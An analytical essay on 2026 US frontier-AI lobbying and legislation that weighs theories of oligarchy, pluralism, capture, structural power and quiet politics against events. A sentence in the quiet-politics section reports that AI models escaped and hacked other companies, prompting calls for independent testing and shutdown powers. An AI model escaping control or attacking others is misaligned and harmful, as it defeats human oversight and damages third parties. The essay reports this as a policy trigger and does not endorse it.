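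The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Developers would have to follow any stricter state rules as well as the federal ones, so the proposal lacks the preemption that most large developers mainly wanted from a federal law. Maloy represents Utah, where the White House had helped to kill a state AI bill, and she said the proposal "leaves room for Utah and other states". Both parties have members who support state power, so strong preemption is hard to pass whoever controls Congress.

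Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that legislation must survive a veto from the Trump administration, which prefers light regulation, and sees this as an opportunity for a moderate law. Developers with access to the White House may need to persuade only Trump, just as opponents of SB 1047 in California needed to persuade only the governor. However, Trump's position could change, and even without a law, some of his officials already block models.

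Investors may expect Democratic control to be expensive for technology companies. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Klaassen and colleagues. If expected rules for frontier models accounted for only 1 percent of that loss, their share would be $25 billion, far more than a disclosure law would cost. But opponents of data centers had also just won nearly every local vote, and share prices can't show which kind of regulation investors feared.

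No frontier AI bill had become law by early December, but on December 3 Trump signed a bipartisan bill that speeds up environmental reviews and permits for energy projects. News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026) reports that many Democrats thought it weakened environmental protection. AI developers probably benefit, because their data centers need new power plants and transmission lines.

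### Whether inaction is a win for wealth

Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce, and it has failed for years to pass a general privacy law, although many companies say they want one. The failure of one AI bill is therefore almost no evidence about the power of AI developers. The energy law shows that Congress can still act when enough members agree, but not that Congress would have regulated frontier models if their developers had been poor.

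Congress's inaction also affected companies differently. Anyone who opposed a federal licensing system or a duty of care avoided them, but the companies that wanted a national law to replace state rules did not get one, despite attempts in a budget bill, a defense bill and several drafts. Anthropic, which had asked for a federal law but opposed preemption without strong duties, did not get the law but did avoid the preemption it opposed.

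Counting inaction as a victory for wealth would require evidence that a bill had enough votes to pass, that a rich person or company asked someone to stop it, and that an official then did. The canceled Senate session and the reported delay over Anthropic come closest, but Cruz gave another reason for the cancellation, and the terms of the delay are unknown. The failed moratorium meets a similar standard for a defeat of wealth, since the companies' request, the vote and their loss are all public.

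Developers will also find doing nothing less attractive once New York and Illinois start enforcing their laws. Each new state law makes a single national standard more valuable to a developer and lets the law's supporters demand more in return. This may be why the proposals have become steadily less favorable to the industry, from a ten-year ban on state laws with no federal duties to a federal minimum that states may exceed.

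That trend is hard to explain if developers control Congress, especially because the developers were growing much richer at the same time. But a sponsor can easily add strict provisions to a bill that isn't close to passing. California's legislators removed their strict provisions only when they were close to getting the governor's signature, and no federal frontier bill has come that close to becoming law.

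## Whether rival AI funders cancel each other out

People with AI fortunes have paid for campaigns on both sides of the fight over frontier AI rules, which makes AI a hard test of Winters and Page's claim that struggles among oligarchs don't cancel their power. In the tax fights that Winters studied, by contrast, the very rich argued with the less rich over who would pay less.

Winters's claim that rich donors do not cancel each other out applies only to threats to their wealth. He writes in *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011) that there is "no oligarchic stance" on abortion, immigration or the rights of women. If frontier AI rules are a similar issue, rival donors can cancel each other out without contradicting him. AI lobbying tests his claim only where a provision would cost all the wealthy AI donors money.

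### Why equal sums are not enough

Suppose that policies lie on a scale from 0, no rules at all, to 10, a complete halt to training. One funder wants a 2, a rival wants a 5 and most voters want a 7. If each funder has 40 percent of the influence and voters have the remaining 20 percent, the result is

0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.2.

Without the funders, policy would be at 7, where voters want it. The two funders are equally strong and disagree with each other, but both want less than voters do, so together they still pull policy below 7. If voters wanted 3.5, exactly between the two funders' positions, the result would be 3.5 with or without the funders. Opposing money therefore cancels out only if what the public wants lies roughly midway between what the funders want.

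These numbers are invented, but polls suggest that the public is at least as strict as the stricter funders. In Verasight's survey, 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system, while the draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress would have required the government to persuade a court first. This is weak evidence, since few respondents were probably thinking about court approval.

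The two sides have spent similar amounts only in some areas. By the end of June, Leading the Future had spent about $24 million on the midterms and Public First $20 million, though the pro-safety side spent more on Alex Bores's primary. The gap is wider in federal lobbying, where Meta's budget is about three times Anthropic's. The Bores race is the best example of the two sides' money canceling out, because the favorite won and promised not to follow either side.

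### How far apart the two sides are

The networks sound like opposites in their publicity. Leading the Future's founders announced that it would "make sure innovation wins", according to Albany CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). After the midterms, Stan reports, Public First called the results a "crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The companies also disagree about specific bills. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a fight in Massachusetts over whether to require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

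The networks' leaders sound closer to agreement in interviews. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future denied that his group opposes state laws and pointed out that it supports the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul had weakened. Brad Carson of Public First said that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Leading the Future has also endorsed three Democrats who all said that AI needs regulation.

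Both sides could therefore accept federal preemption, as the case against cancellation assumes, but on very different terms. Vlasto wants a "broad" national framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "surgical" preemption, and only if Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework the company published in June. That framework, Anthropic (2026), would limit preemption to a few functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators, and would require courts to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.

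The framework also rejects legal immunity for developers that follow the federal rules. This is some of the best evidence of a real disagreement, because liability could cost developers more than any other rule. If people with AI fortunes united against shared threats, we would expect Anthropic to want immunity too.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than this framework, since it left evaluators unlicensed and made it hard to block a model. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the draft didn't include everything the company wants in law. This did not reassure Mowshowitz, because a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. So Anthropic and its rivals seem closest on the power to keep a product off the market, where Winters would expect them to agree.

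OpenAI is harder to place because it asked California to toughen a law it had once opposed while its president was funding a super PAC that wants to override state laws. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent if it cares about who writes the rules. The same suspicion applies to Anthropic. Terry points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress in late November to impose his own proposals on every frontier company.

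Congress has considered proposals that go beyond what the two networks' leaders said they would accept. Two bills outlined in November would let states go further than federal law. If the funders had limited the debate to terms both could accept, these proposals should not have appeared, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

### What kind of champion the public gets

A rich supporter of regulation can still be useful to the public. Anthropic can tell legislators from experience that a safety requirement is workable when another developer says it isn't. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Few advocacy groups could make that point with as much authority.

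But a champion also chooses which of the public's worries to take up. In April, advocacy organizations urged a group of Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support. Their letter, quoted in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), listed rising costs, harm to children, lost jobs, deepfakes and "the concentration of power in a handful of technology companies". Anthropic has campaigned mainly on catastrophic risk. Public First's demands would make powerful companies more transparent but would not reduce their power. Winters told FORO that it is hard to find oligarchs anywhere who have used their political influence to reduce oligarchs' power, and the AI founders have not yet done so.

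Campaign Legal Center goes further and treats OpenAI, Anthropic and the investors as one small group of "mega donors" whose money drowns out everyone else. Their combined donations don't show that they want the same thing, and Anthropic's gifts to Public First came with a ban on election spending. But donors can drown out other people without sharing an aim. Whichever network wins, a candidate who has to answer $20 million of advertising from two AI networks has less time for voters who care about rent.

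Winters makes a similar argument in his recent book. According to Prospect's *Democracy's terrible secret*, he thinks most political conflict distracts from the gap between the very rich and everyone else, and that the rich want to keep it that way. Rival AI campaigns could also distract people from that gap, but so far they seem to be drawing attention to it, because the spending has given politicians in both parties a reason to attack technology billionaires by name.

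### Donors whose money comes from elsewhere

Neither network campaigns for a halt to training. Amodei has written that developers must slow the advance of frontier AI, but Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" such ideas could become policy. The argument against the idea that rival funders cancel each other out is that an option such as a halt makes no progress because nobody with comparable money wants it.

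The idea of halting frontier AI development has a rich sponsor in the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from advanced technology. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. As a charity it can't pay for election ads, so its money isn't fully comparable with a super PAC's. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months, and in 2025 it organized a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Developers kept training despite these appeals.

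Opponents of data centers, by contrast, had far less money than the networks, yet they won nearly every local vote on these facilities, which all large developers need. Having a wealthy sponsor evidently does little to predict whether an option succeeds, at least when voters can decide directly.

Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire who supported Bores, is an even clearer example of a donor acting outside wealth defense. He co-founded Ripple, one of the main funders of Fairshake, and Fairshake's spending protects the source of his fortune. His spending on AI supports rules for another industry and probably does nothing for his wealth.

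Dustin Moskovitz falls in between, because he has invested in Anthropic but was funding work on AI risk before the company existed.

Frontier rules affect two groups of rich people differently. A strict rule may threaten a large part of what AI founders and investors own. For most other billionaires, the issue is closer to immigration, on which they can hold opinions without risking much of their wealth. Winters would expect this second group to divide, and its money may offset some of the first group's. Donors like Larsen and Buterin therefore don't refute his claim, but they limit what it can explain about AI.

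### Pluralism

Robert Dahl's pluralism explains the same facts without assuming that oligarchs rule. His *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) sets three conditions for showing that a small group rules: the group must be well defined, it must disagree with everyone else on a fair sample of important decisions, and it must regularly get its way on them. Funders who disagree about audits and liability have trouble meeting even the first condition.

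Dahl then studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). He found that mostly different people influenced party nominations, urban redevelopment and public schools. Money was one of several political resources, along with votes, expertise, time and popularity, and people short of one could use another.

On this view, coalitions for and against AI rules should change from bill to bill, and money should work best when opponents lack the resources to match it. Provisions with the best-organized opposition should be the ones that are dropped. In Illinois, for example, TechNet opposed independent audits, Anthropic supported the bill, and the audits survived.

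The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that Dahl's method misses the power to keep a question from being raised. The gap was a serious problem for studying AI policy in 2022, when hardly any legislator was considering limits on frontier models. It is less serious now that members of Congress have proposed emergency shutdown orders, although nobody knows which proposals their sponsors dropped before publishing them.

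### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be stricter in states where railroads carried freight over short distances and so faced the greatest threat from trucks. He thought such rules passed because a few companies gained a lot from them, while the people harmed each lost too little to organize against them.

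Stigler's theory predicts that the largest developers will support frontier rules. They would accept duties with a high fixed cost, which weighs most on smaller companies, and oppose anything that costs them more than it costs their challengers.

Compliance costs could have this effect just above the revenue threshold of $500 million. If a law costs $50 million a year, the generous estimate used earlier, a developer with $600 million in revenue would spend about 8 percent of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue pace, would spend about 0.07 percent. The smaller company would probably have fewer models to test and so spend less than $50 million, but compliance could still take a many times larger share of its revenue.

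But the thresholds exempt most start-ups, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though they could easily have afforded its audits. Regulatory capture therefore explains some of Anthropic's support for rules better than it explains lobbying across the industry.

### Structural power

Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist who had written with Dahl, came to doubt that business was just another interest group. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he argued that governments depend on companies to invest and create jobs but can't order them to, so officials have to offer inducements. If investment falls, people lose their jobs and vote the officials out, so officials avoid policies that might scare companies away, even when no one lobbies them.

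Officials' fear of losing investment would explain why rival developers don't cancel each other out. Anthropic and OpenAI can disagree on every clause of a bill, but both are spending heavily on computing, and officials worry about losing their combined investment. If so, lobbying matters less, and the provisions that are dropped should be those most likely to drive investment away, with little regard to who supports the rules.

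Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after companies warned him that they might leave California, which fits the idea that threats to leave give companies influence. But Scott Wiener, the bill's author, argued that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. If so, a company that moved its offices would have reduced California's tax revenue without escaping the law, and its threat should have been less convincing than a factory owner's.

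The data center votes are a bigger problem for Lindblom's account. He argues that officials lose office because investment goes elsewhere, but officials in Piqua, Ohio, lost office for welcoming Meta's data center.

### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business has more influence over policy when the public pays little attention. He studied the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Most voters knew and cared little about the subject, so politicians left it to managers, who had the expertise, sat on the committees that drafted the rules and influenced how journalists explained them. These advantages helped managers much less when the public started paying attention to an issue, as it did with executives' pay.

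Applied to AI, this predicts that lobbying will work best on technical provisions that nobody outside the field is following, and that rules will become stricter as the public notices them. Both happened in California. SB 53 lost its independent audits in a late amendment in 2025. After models escaped and hacked other companies in 2026, Newsom's administration recommended independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. Hashim also thinks Congress should now pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors drafted before the summer's incidents made AI safety a much bigger political issue.

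Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' anger over data centers with helping Democrats win and reports that well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled. But people who are angry about a data center can know nothing about incident reports, so frontier rules may still be quiet politics, settled with little public attention even while AI in general gets a lot of it. If so, developers should from now on have the most success after laws have passed, in the writing of audit standards and in negotiations with regulators.

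SB 1047 is the awkward case. Actors, Nobel laureates and members of Congress argued about it in public, and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

Culpepper's theory also suggests that rival spending could help the public even if the money never cancels out, because a funder who attacks another funder attracts journalists, which makes quiet lobbying harder. Winters would make a similar prediction about the effect of the hacks, because he thinks oligarchs are weakest in a crisis. But the crises he has in mind are wars and depressions, so strict rules passed in a calm year with high public interest would support Culpepper's theory over his.

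### The predictions compared

| Explanation | Who supports frontier rules | When money works | Which provisions fall | AI fact in favor | AI fact against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oligarchy (Winters and Page) | Mostly people whose fortunes the rules don't threaten | When large fortunes are at stake | Those that cost the very rich most | California and New York dropped bans on risky releases | The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium that most of the largest companies wanted |
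| Pluralism (Dahl) | Coalitions that change with the issue | When opponents lack votes, expertise or money of their own | Those with the best-organized opposition | Illinois kept audits despite TechNet's objections | Most Americans want a federal power to block risky models, and Congress hasn't created one |
| Capture (Stigler) | The largest developers | When a few companies gain and many people each lose a little | Those that burden large developers more than small ones | Anthropic endorsed a law that required what it already did | Revenue thresholds exempt most start-ups |
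| Structural power (Lindblom) | Makes little difference | Seldom needed | Those that might drive investment away | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after warnings that companies would leave | Piqua's voters removed officials who had welcomed a data center |
| Quiet politics (Culpepper) | Voters and politicians, once the issue is prominent | When few people are watching | Technical ones | SB 53 lost its audits in a late amendment | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite national attention |

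Oligarchy, capture and structural power all predict that expensive provisions will be dropped, so the loss of the release bans can't help us choose between them. Better tests are rules that would cost developers a lot but drive away little investment, or the reverse. Strict liability would be one such rule if it applied regardless of where a developer has its offices, because it would put fortunes at risk but give companies little reason to move.

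### Critics who think the safety side is stronger

Some critics reject the idea that America is an oligarchy. In *America Isn't an Oligarchy*, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that most of the federal budget goes to Medicare, Social Security, Medicaid, defense and interest on the debt, and that billionaires neither created these programs nor keep them going. This is a good argument against the theory that the rich control everything. But Winters's theory is mostly about who pays for the programs, and frontier AI rules hardly appear in the budget, so Cowen's evidence doesn't settle who pays or who shapes those rules.

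Others accept that money distorts AI policy but think the distortion favors regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on frightening people. Marc Andreessen had made a broader version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), borrowing an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol on principle, and bootleggers supported it because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks AI safety has both sincere believers and executives who stand to profit from regulation, and that the executives usually win.

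Andreessen is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, so he has his own interest, but the critics do have evidence. Moskovitz's foundation funded the institute whose staff helped write President Biden's order on AI. Supporters of regulation outspent Leading the Future in the Bores race. Three states have passed frontier AI laws over objections from much of the industry.

The strongest reply is that a dominant lobby would have won more. Safety groups lost SB 1047, New York's ban on risky releases and Biden's order, and Congress has passed no frontier law. In most of these fights, the safety groups had public opinion on their side as well as money. They may be influential, but it is hard to call them dominant when they get less than most voters support.

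The reply is weaker against a more modest version of the criticism, which is that a few rich donors may have chosen the subject even though they lost many of the fights over it. Without their decade of grants, legislators worried about AI might have started with jobs, children or electricity bills and never written laws about catastrophic risk. Setting the agenda this way would be a considerable use of private wealth in politics, but not wealth defense, because most of the donors had little to gain from the rules they paid people to study.
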